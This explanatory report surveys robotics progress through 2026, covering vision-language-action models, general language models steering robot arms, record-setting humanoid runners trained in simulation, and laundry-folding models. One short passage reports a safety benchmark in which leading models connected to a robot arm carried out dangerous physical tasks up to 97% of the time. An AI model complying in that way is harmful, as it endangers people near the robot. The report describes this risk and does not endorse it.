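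Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are far from reliable even on everyday tasks. RoboChallenge tests models on 30 real-robot tasks, including placing objects and using tools. Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026) reported in January that the leader, a VLA from the startup Spirit AI, succeeded 50.33% of the time and that no other model was above 50%. The company's chief executive, Han Fengtao, nevertheless expected a wider range of service robots within two to three years, or by about January 2029.

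Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes companies that build robot models from video-generating models, large-scale simulation or recordings of real robots rather than from language models. In August 2026 Generalist, one of the companies that collect recordings, showed a model that could learn a task from a single human demonstration. When told to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, the robot first removed the paper. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that people in the field had wondered whether all such flexibility came from the language model, and that results like these were removing that worry. These claims come from the company itself, but they are a reason not to credit language models with all the progress since 2022.

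Some developers keep the two-part design of SayCan and build "embodied-reasoning" models, which interpret the scene and plan while other software controls the robot's movements. It is unclear whether the special training helps. UDN's *機器人大腦評測榜單揭曉 阿里、中興並列全球第三* reports that two general models, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, came first and second in the 2026 ranking of robot "brains" by SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluator. *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test of language models steering a simple wheeled robot, found no gain from embodied-reasoning training. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (Bang, Bae and colleagues, 2026) did find one, after training a model of about 8 billion parameters to recognise objects, plan steps, predict whether an action would work and judge whether the goal had been reached. In simulated household tasks, average success rose by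 8.86% over a model trained mainly to imitate. Perhaps small models benefit from special training in skills that the largest models already have from general training, though the two tests differ too much to settle it.

### A general language model at the controls

Since the summer of 2026, researchers have also tried leaving out the specialised robot model. In July, Anthropic tested general language models on LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks for a robot arm. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, while MolmoAct, a specialised VLA, scored 86%, according to Understanding Robots. The general models did better at writing programs for robots, and one of their programs made a four-legged robot walk slowly through a maze.

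OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, gave it a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and got a good painting after five tries. According to an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times, OpenAI had not designed Astra to interact with the physical world.

Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a control loop in which the model, Astra, receives a camera image and writes out where the gripper should go next. Ordinary software then uses trigonometry to calculate the joint angles that put the gripper there, the arm moves, and Astra receives a new image.

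In tests by the independent evaluator Robocurve, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with a 5% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Astra fit a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate for the block could be from about 75% to nearly 100%, but the difference between the two tasks is too large to be luck. Both tasks begin with picking up a small object, and the puzzle piece then has to go into an exact position.

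Speed is the other obstacle. Astra pauses for seconds before each movement. In Robocurve's test with the paper-covered bowl, another general model, Claude Opus 5, took seven minutes to finish, while a specialised model took seven seconds. Such delays are workable in tabletop tasks but not for a walking robot. Huxiu reports that when someone let Astra control a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds because the model could not keep up. Anthropic found a similar limit with Claude Opus 4.7, which struggled to steer a robot dog to nudge a beach ball back to base. The task takes quick corrections whenever the ball drifts, and people with some practice could do it. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics and attributes the progress it did see to general scaling, which fits the Google team's 2022 prediction.

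Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. But Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too big to run on the robot. A robot that depends on a distant computer also needs a backup for when the connection drops. Faster models would address some of these objections. A small local model for quick reactions could address others, but that would bring back the two-part design.

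### Right plan, failed movement

The SayCan drawer test separated planning from movement, and several tests in 2026 do the same on a larger scale. RoboDojo, a benchmark from a group of universities, has 42 simulated tasks. Some need precise movement, such as putting tubes in a rack, while others need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did very well on the knowledge tasks and struggled with precision, while the best specialised models did very well on precision and struggled with the knowledge tasks. Astra briefly had the highest average, but adding a few more precision tasks could have changed that.

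On 25 November, the evaluator Artificial Analysis published a test in which nine language models wrote programs to run a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked five dishes in total. In every successful attempt to shelve a box, the robot squeezed it between its palms without using its fingers. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

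*Robots' Last Exam*, released three days later, tested the same jobs with two different bodies. It has 16 complete workflows set in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. In one version the models controlled free-floating grippers, and Claude Fable 5.2 finished five workflows, the most of any model. In the other they controlled a simulated two-armed robot with a realistic range of motion, and none of the nine models finished any, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. The robot's physical limits explain the drop from five to zero, but not the 11 workflows that Fable 5.2 failed without them. Fable 5.2 also completed 46 of 80 single steps when the testers had set up the starting position, so part of the difficulty lies in carrying out a long series of steps.

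Planning was recently a weakness in simpler settings too. The robot in *Butter-Bench* needed no dexterity, yet in October 2025 the best language models scored 40% and people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble planning several steps through space and understanding what people wanted in social situations.

Some failures that look like clumsiness come from the software between the model and the robot. When Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. The evaluators then added tools that let Astra change the arm's speed and send several commands at once. With these tools, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes, and the average cost per attempt fell from about $164 to $13.

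A robot that follows requests well also has to decline some. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports on a safety benchmark in which leading models connected to a robot arm went ahead with dangerous physical tasks up to 97% of the time.

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects the movement problem to be solved soon. Gajewski told The Economist that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, the AI needed to chain them together will already exist, and that a robot will be assembling copies of itself in less than two years. Five finished workflows out of 16 suggest that the AI for chaining is less ready than Gajewski expects. Reliable dexterity is even further off. In 2022 Karol Hausman helped build SayCan, whose robot fetched Coke cans on request. Hausman, now a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said in Understanding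 AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that picking up a Coke can "turns out to be very, very difficult".

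## Running a road race

The road race is the only one of the 2016 survey's three robot tasks that robots have managed earlier than the published forecast, and language models contributed almost nothing to it. The training method, reinforcement learning in simulation, already worked on a real four-legged robot in 2019. The best two-legged robot in a 2025 half-marathon averaged only about 8 km/h, a slow jog, but a year later a robot beat the human record.

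### From a slow jog to a record

In 2021 Cassie, a two-legged robot with knees that bend like an ostrich's, covered 5 km in 53 minutes and 3 seconds. According to Oregon State University's *Cassie the robot*, that time included about six and a half minutes of resets after two falls. Cassie fell once because a computer overheated and once because it took a turn too fast.

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. Only six of the 21 entrants finished (Semafor, *China’s robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances*, 2026). The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds (Mint, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record*, 2026). Operators had to guide the robots throughout the race.

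On 19 April 2026 a robot built by Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker, won the second race in 50:26. The news agency WAM (2026) put its average speed at about 25 km/h and reported that it navigated autonomously. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon a month earlier. More than 100 teams took part in the robot race, and about 40% of the robots steered themselves.

A second Honor robot finished in 48:19 under remote control. The organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), which turned 48:19 into 57:59 and gave the win to the autonomous robot. Semafor reported on the day that the winner had crashed, needed human help and was under remote control. The other accounts and the official ranking contradict the claim about remote control, and Semafor may have confused the two Honor robots.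 Autonomous robots could still receive help. The rules let staff intervene in four defined situations, and support crews followed in vehicles to deal with flat or overheated batteries.

The survey asked about 5 km. At the winner's average pace, that distance takes

5 × 3,026 s / 21.0975 = 717 s, or 11:57.

At Kiplimo's record pace, 5 kilometers takes 13:35. Specialists run faster over that distance. Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia set a road record of 12:49 in 2021, and Joshua Cheptegei of Uganda set a track record of 12:35 in 2020. The robot held a faster pace than either over about four times the distance. The survey's wording doesn't require the robot to steer itself, so the remote-controlled run, which averaged 11:27 per 5 kilometers, arguably counts too.

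The wording also requires a race against the fastest runners, which has not happened. In Beijing the robots and the 12,000 human runners used parallel courses to avoid collisions, according to The Decoder's *Humanoid robots outrun humans at Beijing's second robot half marathon*. The other conditions look easier to meet. The course resembled city streets, with turns of nearly 90 degrees, an uphill gradient of up to 8% and 100 metres of climbing in total. One team changed its robot's battery only once in 21 km, which suggests that a 5 km race would need no change. Because the survey concerned only what a well-funded laboratory could build within a year, the task was probably feasible by April 2026.

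Robots also beat the human record over 100 metres. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, ran the distance in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games on 25 August 2026, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). It won the final the next day in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026).

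| Runner | Year | 100 m time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, official record | 2022 | 24.37 s | 4.1 m/s |
| Tiangong, winner of the first Robot Games | 2025 | 21.50 s | 4.7 m/s |
| Usain Bolt, human record | 2009 | 9.58 s | 10.4 m/s |
| Tiangong Ultra, semi-final | 2026 | 8.86 s | 11.3 m/s |
| Tiangong Ultra, final | 2026 | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s |

The 2025 time comes from OhMyGeek!'s *Los robots Tiangong bajan de los nueve segundos en los 100 metros* (2026). Understanding AI also puts it above 20 seconds, but Global Times gives the best time that year as "over 12 seconds".

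Tiangong Ultra won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, against a human record of 43.03, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). OhMyGeek! reports the makers' figure of 2:21.64 for 1,500 metres. If that is right, Tiangong robots averaged about 10.6 m/s over 1,500 metres and 10.5 m/s over 400. People run 1,500 metres much more slowly than 400 because their muscles tire, whereas robots are limited by heat and battery charge.

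### Learning to run in a simulator

*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Noetix Robotics and Tsinghua University, gives an unusually complete recipe for a sprinting robot. The team trained a policy for a humanoid 1.8 metres tall with 17 motorised joints. The policy uses no camera. It takes in the robot's tilt, rotation, joint angles and joint speeds over the last fifth of a second, along with a command such as "run forward at 6.5 m/s", and outputs a target angle for each joint 50 times a second. A simple controller turns these targets into motor torque.

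Training begins with a physics model of the robot. Eight graphics cards each simulate 4,096 copies of it, so 32,768 robots practise at once, in attempts of up to 20 simulated seconds. At first they fall almost immediately, and the simulator puts each fallen robot back on its feet to try again. Training takes about 15 hours.

All the copies share one policy, with some randomness added so that they try different movements. A second neural network, the critic, predicts how many points a robot will collect from its current situation. Training makes a movement more likely if it led to more points than predicted, and less likely if it led to fewer. Since the critic is needed only during training, engineers can give it information that the real robot cannot measure, such as its exact speed.

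The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also limits how much the policy changes at each update. It maximises the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A),

where A is how much better the movement turned out than the critic predicted, ρ is the movement's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If a movement earned 2 points more than expected, making it 1.2 times as likely raises this quantity to 2.4, and making it more likely still gains nothing. Without such a limit, a few lucky strides could spoil a policy that had taken hours to train.

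Huang and colleagues set γ, the discount factor for later points, at 0.99 per step, so points earned one second (50 steps) ahead count for about 60% of their value, and points two seconds ahead for about 37%. A robot that falls on its next stride earns none of these later points.

These are the main terms of the score:

| The robot gains or loses points for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | +5 |
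| Moving in the commanded direction | +3 |
| Forward speed | +2 |
| Keeping its torso level | +1 |
| Feet less than 20 cm apart | −5 |
| Exceeding the limits on joint angles | −5 |
| Contact with any part except the feet | −1 |
| Abrupt changes between one command and the next | −0.1 |
| Motor power, squared | −0.005 |

The weights are not directly comparable because the quantities they multiply differ in size. Squared motor power, for example, is a large number, so even a tiny weight on it matters.

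A separate style score makes up a fifth of the total score. Four small networks, one each for standing, turning on the spot, walking and running, rate how closely the robot's movement resembles 268 seconds of recorded human motion. When the style score could be negative, the policy learned to end its runs early because that stopped it from losing more points. The engineers changed the formula so that style could only add points.

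Turning at speed took a more careful choice of score. The usual method rewards the robot for matching a commanded rate of rotation. In a sprint, however, every stride twists the torso left and right, and those twists drown out the slower rotation of a real turn. Huang and colleagues rewarded the direction of travel instead, with

exp(−e/0.49) − 0.1·e, where e = 1 − cos(angle off course).

The score used in training is about 0.97 for a robot 10 degrees off course, 0.31 for one 60 degrees off, and 0.03 for one running at right angles to its target. In a simulated test where a perfect turn had a radius of 18.6 metres, the policy trained with this score turned with a radius of 24.2 metres, compared with 146.7 metres for a policy trained on rotation rate. The better policy also leaned into bends by up to 25 degrees, although the score rewarded a level torso.

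Training difficulty has to rise gradually. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) uses a system of levels borrowed from video games. A robot that crosses its patch of ground moves on to steeper slopes or higher steps, and one that covers less than half the expected distance moves back to easier ground. *SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly raises the commanded speed in stages. When the robot was trained to sprint from the start, its top speed was 4.48 m/s instead of 5.96 m/s.

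### From the simulator to the track

A policy that has practised in only one simulated world may rely on details that are slightly wrong. Real motors respond late, real batteries weigh a little more or less than the drawings state, and real ground is more or less slippery. Engineers therefore vary these properties from one simulated robot to the next, a technique called domain randomisation. If ξ stands for one set of physical properties, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

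E over ξ of [r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …],

that is, the best average score across all the variations. If the variations are wide enough, the real robot behaves like one more of them.

Huang and colleagues varied friction, motor strength and other properties. They changed the robot's mass by up to 5 kg, moved its centre of mass by up to 5 cm and delayed its commands by up to 20 milliseconds, during which a robot at top speed travels about 14 cm. They also gave each robot a random shove every 5 to 10 seconds. They then loaded the policy onto the physical robot without further training. A lighter version of the robot ran 100 metres on an athletics track in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 m/s.

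By 2019, this kind of sim-to-real transfer worked on legged robots that are hard to control. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Until then, experts had spent months designing and tuning a controller for each new movement. Reinforcement learning on the physical robot would have taken weeks or months and caused sudden, chaotic movements. The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary computer with one graphics card, so the longest training run, eleven hours, gave the policy the equivalent of about 15 months of practice. ANYmal ran 25% faster than its previous record and learned to get up after a fall.

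Hwangbo and colleagues pointed out that randomisation can make a policy perform less well on the actual robot, because the policy must cope with many different bodies. They therefore also made the simulator more accurate. Well-known equations describe rigid limbs joined by good bearings, but not ANYmal's springy motors. The team recorded how the real motors responded to commands, trained a small network to predict the resulting torque, and put that network inside the simulator.

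Two years later, Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots on one graphics card. Their policies learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty. Comparable policies for uneven ground had previously taken 12 to 120 hours to train. Shorter training lets engineers test many more versions of a score.

Two-legged robots fall more easily, and at first they lost more speed when moved from simulation to the real world. *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* (Crowley, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes Cassie's record attempts of May 2022. Cassie could run at 5 m/s in simulation without falling, but the same policy could not do this on the real robot, which ran at about 4 m/s. In 2026, Wei and colleagues found almost no such gap with the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. At a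 commanded speed of 6 m/s, it averaged 5.96 m/s in simulation and 5.91 m/s in reality. Their policy needed 6.5 hours of training on one graphics card. The robots differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap has clearly narrowed.

None of these controllers uses a language model. The sprinting policy of Huang and colleagues has about 472,000 parameters, roughly 1/7,000 as many as π0, the vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. It does contain one layer of a transformer, the network design behind language models. In simulation, policies with older network designs were just as fast in a straight line, but they took bends much wider or fell.

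### Why a simulator is enough

Running suits this method because little of the world has to be simulated. The robot touches only the ground, which doesn't move or change shape. The engineers know the robot's body in detail, and a policy without cameras doesn't need realistic images. Success is also easy to score, because the simulator always has the robot's speed. Cloth and tightly fitting parts are far harder to simulate accurately.

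A simulated humanoid that falls can be reset at once without repairs, and the policy learns from these falls which movements to avoid. A human demonstrator could not supply the same information, because a person steering a running robot by remote control cannot choose angles for all its joints fifty times a second.

The method works only to the extent that the simulation resembles the real world. Huang and colleagues trained on flat, gently sloping and slightly rough ground, and they expect stairs or broken ground to require cameras or other sensors. *Chasing Autonomy* (Olkin, Compton and colleagues, 2026) added such sensors and a route planner to a running G1, which then avoided obstacles outdoors. The G1 reached 3.3 m/s, a little over half the speed Wei and colleagues achieved with the same robot model.

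### Motors, heat and price

The training method was well established by 2021, so it can't alone explain a fall from 21.5 to 8.64 seconds between 2025 and 2026. Hardware explains part of the improvement. In Huang and colleagues' fastest tests, the hip and knee motors worked at about 99% of their maximum torque, and when the team relaxed that limit in simulation, the robot ran faster. A smaller humanoid trained with the same method, 1.36 metres tall and with weaker motors, took 22 seconds to run 100 metres.

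Honor spent a year designing its half-marathon robot. It has legs 90 to 95 cm long, modelled on those of elite runners, and a liquid cooling system adapted from smartphones, according to The Decoder. Cooling matters over 21 km because motors that work hard for most of an hour overheat. China Today reports that liquid cooling lowered the temperature of some robots' main joints from 70–80°C to about 60°C, and that teams cut battery changes to under ten seconds.

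Other industries paid for much of this progress. According to the Hindustan Times article, consumer drones created demand for small, strong electric motors, and electric cars did the same for batteries. The article reports that a humanoid cost a New York University laboratory about $1 million in the mid-2000s and that an equivalent now costs around $50,000. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. This doesn't mean that any one robot became 72% cheaper, because an average can also fall when buyers choose smaller models.

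Lower prices let more teams experiment. The half-marathon grew from about 20 teams to more than 100 in a year. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) lists three Tiangong robots, entered by different teams, that beat Bolt's time in the preliminaries. All five foreign teams in the half-marathon used robots built in China, where the government subsidizes the industry.

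### Records and useful work

The sprinting robots had trouble stopping. Tiangong Ultra hit a padded barrier after its 8.86-second run and fell with sparks flying from its waist. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) describes robots collapsing one by one beyond the finish line after the final, and staff carrying some of them away on stretchers. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the run was a significant milestone because balance, impacts and motor performance all become harder at speed. Hong thought the more meaningful questions after the fall were whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and carry on after a mistake.

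Tests of the Noetix robot support that concern. In simulation, it recovered from every hard shove while running at 5.5 m/s. At 6.5 m/s, it recovered from only 56% of backward shoves and 72% of sideways ones, because its motors were already near their limit and could not supply the extra force it needed. Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the general difficulty the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot can perform a practised routine very well and still crash when it meets a kerb or a child that was not in the simulation.

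A robot also doesn't learn to use its hands by running. Théophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that manipulation is the core unsolved problem and that solving it would unlock "90% plus of the value" in robotics. Gervet's company sells robot software and has an interest in that view, but Hausman of Physical Intelligence and other roboticists say much the same.

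Racing does yield some things that working robots need. Du Xiaodi, an engineer at Honor, expects the company's work on cooling and structural reliability to carry over to industrial machines. Better joints and longer battery life would help any robot that has to work a full shift. But more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in the Hindustan Times article. The same article describes a robot that answers the door and takes deliveries at an industrial unit in Brooklyn. It has two multi-jointed arms, pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs.

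## Folding laundry

Respondents to the 2016 survey expected robots to fold laundry by 2022, well before robots could win a road race. By the end of 2022, no robot could fold a basket of clothes at close to a shop worker's pace. Progress then sped up. In 2024 robots took crumpled clothes out of a bin and folded them, and by February 2026 a company was using robots to fold customers' washing in a San Francisco laundromat. Most of the improvement came from recorded human demonstrations and the robots' own practice, though language models also helped.

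### Twenty-five minutes a towel

In 2010 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a PR2 robot to fold towels it had never handled. The robot lifted a towel from a pile, turned it in front of its cameras until the software found corners to hold, and folded it on a table. It succeeded in all 50 trials but took an average of 1,478 seconds, or nearly 25 minutes, per towel. The method also depended on the towel being rectangular, unlike a shirt.

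Two companies tried to sell dedicated machines instead. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers built Laundroid, a wardrobe-sized cabinet that sorted through a heap of clothes and took several minutes per item. The company went bankrupt in 2019. FoldiMate's machine was faster because its owner had to find each shirt's shoulders, straighten the cloth and clip it to the front by hand. FoldiMate closed in 2021.

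### Why cloth is hard

Six numbers describe the position and rotation of a rigid cup, three for each. A simulator that models a towel as a 50-by-50 grid of points has to track 2,500 positions, or 7,500 numbers, and calculate how each point pulls on its neighbours and where the layers touch. The results differ between denim and fleece. Different garments also need different folding strategies, as Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) points out.

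A camera can't see most of a crumpled shirt. The collar may be inside the heap, and what looks like a corner may be a crease. According to the *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report* (2025), earlier systems could fold clothes that were already flat, but twisted or crumpled clothes are much harder because the robot first has to find the right corners to grasp. The robot in that report may need several attempts to flatten a garment. With no overall time limit, it succeeded almost 90% of the time.

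### A second of movement at a time

Physical Intelligence's first model, *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), set the pattern for its later ones. Operators first recorded demonstrations by teleoperating seven kinds of robot through 68 tasks, and the team trained the model on more than 10,000 hours of recordings. Laundry made up a large share of these, so the team gave each combination of task and robot a weight of n^0.43, where n is the number of examples. A combination with 100 times as many examples as another therefore counted only about seven times as much.

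The team then trained the model further on a smaller, tidier set of recordings for each difficult task. The simplest tasks needed 5 hours of recordings and the hardest 100 or more. Black and colleagues argue that a policy needs both kinds of data. Tidy recordings contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them doesn't learn to recover from one. The larger, messier set shows plenty of recoveries but no consistent, fluent way of working.

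The network started as PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, already trained on web images and text. The team added a smaller network of 300 million parameters, called the action expert, to produce the movements.

A policy that picks one small movement at a time has to run again for every movement, and each run is another chance to drift off course. π0 instead outputs 50 movements together, called a chunk, which is one second of motion at 50 movements a second. For a robot with two arms, each movement is 14 numbers, so a chunk has 700. With the later model π0.7, the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 movements before switching to a newer chunk, which the network has prepared in the meantime from more recent camera images.

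A method called flow matching produces those 700 numbers without averaging different demonstrators' movements. If half the demonstrators start with the left sleeve and half with the right, a network trained to give the single answer closest to all the recordings will send the robot's hand to the middle of the shirt. Flow matching instead starts from random numbers and changes them, in small steps, into one movement that a demonstrator might have made.

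In training, the program takes a recorded chunk A and some random noise ε, and mixes them:

A_τ = τ·A + (1 − τ)·ε,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network receives the mixture, the value of τ, the camera images and the instruction, and has to output the direction from the noise to the recording, which is A − ε. Take just one of the 700 numbers, with a recorded value of 4 and a noise value of −1. At τ = 0.3 the mixture is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.5, and the correct output is 5.

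When the robot is working there is no recording, so the program starts with noise and follows the network's output v in ten steps:

A_(τ+0.1) = A_τ + 0.1·v.

In the example, each step adds 0.5, so ten steps lead from −1 to 4. When the robot could reach for either of two sleeves, the network's first outputs point somewhere between them. As the numbers drift towards one sleeve, nearly all the recordings that could have led there show the robot reaching for that sleeve, so the outputs turn towards it. RT-2 produced its movements one number at a time and rounded each number coarsely. Flow matching produces the whole chunk at once without this rounding, so the motion is smoother.

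Black and colleagues tested π0 on folding in two ways. With no extra training for the task, it scored nearly full marks over ten attempts at folding a T-shirt that started flat. In the harder test, the robot had to take crumpled clothes out of a bin, fold each item and add it to a stack. After extra training, π0 earned more than half the available marks on this and on each of the other long tasks in the group, such as packing eggs. The marks measured how much of each task the robot completed, not how many garments it folded per hour.

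### Learning from its own attempts

A policy trained only to copy people can compound its own errors. If the gripper closes 2 cm from the right spot, the shirt ends up in a shape that the recorded demonstrations don't contain, and the policy is then more likely to make a bigger mistake. Physical Intelligence says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that succeeding every time, at a human pace, is very hard. Its Recap method addresses this by letting the robot practise and learn from the results.

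In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robot attempts the task and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert may also take over by teleoperation to correct a mistake. A value function, the counterpart of the critic in running, then learns to predict how many steps remain before the robot finishes. Each step subtracts one point and a failed attempt subtracts a large penalty, so the value V of a situation is minus the number of steps still expected.

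The value function makes it possible to judge each second of work separately. For 50 steps of movement, the advantage is

−50 + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose 3,000 steps, or one minute, remain on a shirt. If the robot pulls the hem straight, and a second later only 2,900 steps remain, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because one second of work has cut the remaining time by two seconds. If the sleeve slips and 3,200 steps remain, the advantage is −250. This helps to find the real cause of a failure, since a bad grasp lowers the value at once, even if the fold doesn't go wrong until half a minute later.

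The program turns each advantage into a positive or negative label and adds it as text to the policy's input. The policy trains on all the data and learns which movements go with each label. When the robot is working, the program always supplies the positive label, so the policy produces movements like the better ones in its training data. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, it lowered that share to about 10%, because the demonstrations had produced a policy that was reliable but slow. The team always labelled human corrections as positive.

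This is also reinforcement learning, but on a much smaller scale than for running. The sprinting robot practised as 32,768 simulated copies, whereas four real robots made 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each round. Proximal policy optimisation, the usual algorithm for running, did much worse at folding when Amin and colleagues gave it the same data. It works best with fresh attempts after every few small updates, and real robots can't produce them quickly enough.

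Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, used a related method in the LeHome Challenge, a garment-folding contest held with a robotics conference. Working alone, Larchenko came first of 62 teams in a simulated round and second in the final on real robots. Simulated cloth can therefore be somewhat useful now, but moving to real garments took careful camera alignment, heavy variation of the training images and human corrections. Larchenko ran few controlled comparisons, so it isn't clear which of these steps mattered.

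### Success and speed

The trials of Physical Intelligence's models differ in what the robot folded, how the garment started and how long the robot had.

| Model | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | T-shirt, starting flat | Nearly full marks over 10 attempts |
| π∗0.6 (2025) | T-shirt or shorts from a basket, folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Over 90% |
| π∗0.6 (2025) | Button-up shirt from a basket, folded and stacked within 500 seconds | Below 90% |
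| π∗0.6 (2025) | One orange T-shirt, starting flat, collar facing up, within 200 seconds | 97% |
| π0.7 (2026) | T-shirt, starting flat, on a type of robot with no folding data | 80% |

The orange T-shirt started in a position from which the earlier policy had often folded it with the collar face down. Practice almost eliminated this mistake, so the method can correct a specific recurring error.

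With T-shirts and shorts, the first round of practice raised the success rate above 90%, and the two rounds together increased the number of successful folds per hour by 50%. Button-up shirts were the hardest of the 11 kinds of item the robot practised on. Practice more than doubled the number it folded per hour and roughly halved its failures.

Physical Intelligence plots these results on a scale that ends at 70 successful folds an hour, so even the fastest model needed more than 51 seconds per garment. In another demonstration, π∗0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it. Amin and colleagues report that the run took over two hours, or fewer than 25 items an hour. This slower rate is probably the better guide to household laundry, because the robot ran without interruption and the mix of clothes was harder to fold than a pile of T-shirts.

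In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) then trained one general model to do the specialists' work. Its training data included π∗0.6's practice attempts, including failures. To stop the model from copying the failures, the team labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. In use, the model is prompted for a fast, top-quality attempt without mistakes. It matched the specialist's success rates on laundry and folded the button-up shirts faster. The paper gives speed relative to the specialist, not in garments per hour.

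The most surprising result came from a pair of UR5e arms, which are industrial arms, heavier and longer than the light ones on which the team had recorded its folding. The team had no laundry data from the UR5e, yet π0.7 folded T-shirts with the pair 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation, did the same task by remote control and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had folded shirts with the light arms but never with the UR5e, and got no practice. (The paper reports 30 human attempts, which can't give exactly 80.6%, so one of the two figures is slightly off.) On a score that gives credit for partly finished folds, the operators got 90.9% and π0.7 got 85.6%.

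π0.7 also changed its technique on the UR5e. Operators of the light arms often tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but π0.7 reached straight down, which suits the UR5e better. A separate model helped by generating images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

The result is good evidence that a folding skill can transfer from one robot to another, which matters because demonstrations are expensive to collect on heavy industrial arms. It is not very useful as a comparison with human folding, because the operators were controlling an unfamiliar machine and had been told to aim for success. A person using bare hands would rarely fail to fold a flat T-shirt.

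### Language models or demonstrations

Nobody has run an experiment that cleanly separates the two contributions. Black and colleagues came closest when they compared π0 with π0-small, which they trained on robot data without starting from a vision-language model. π0 did better across a set of tasks that included shirt folding, but it is also seven times larger. The team concedes that the comparison can't be made fair, because large networks are difficult to train on robot data without a pretrained start.

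π0-small nevertheless beat OpenVLA, a model about 15 times its size, which did start from a vision-language model but couldn't output movements in chunks. Black and colleagues had trained OpenVLA on the same recordings, though for fewer steps than their main model. So a language-model start was not enough to make a good folder, and a model without one could do better if it had the right way of producing movement.

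The evidence for demonstrations is more direct. π0 did worse when the team trained it only on recordings of the task at hand, without the 10,000 hours of other robot work, and the gap was widest on the hardest tasks. Ai and colleagues trained versions of π0.7 on all of their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts, and on the best 30%, 50% and 80%. When the recordings were labeled for quality, performance kept improving as they added worse ones, but without the labels, more data could make the model worse. Practice on real robots accounts for the doubled speed on button-up shirts, since π∗0.6 had the same pretraining before and after the practice.

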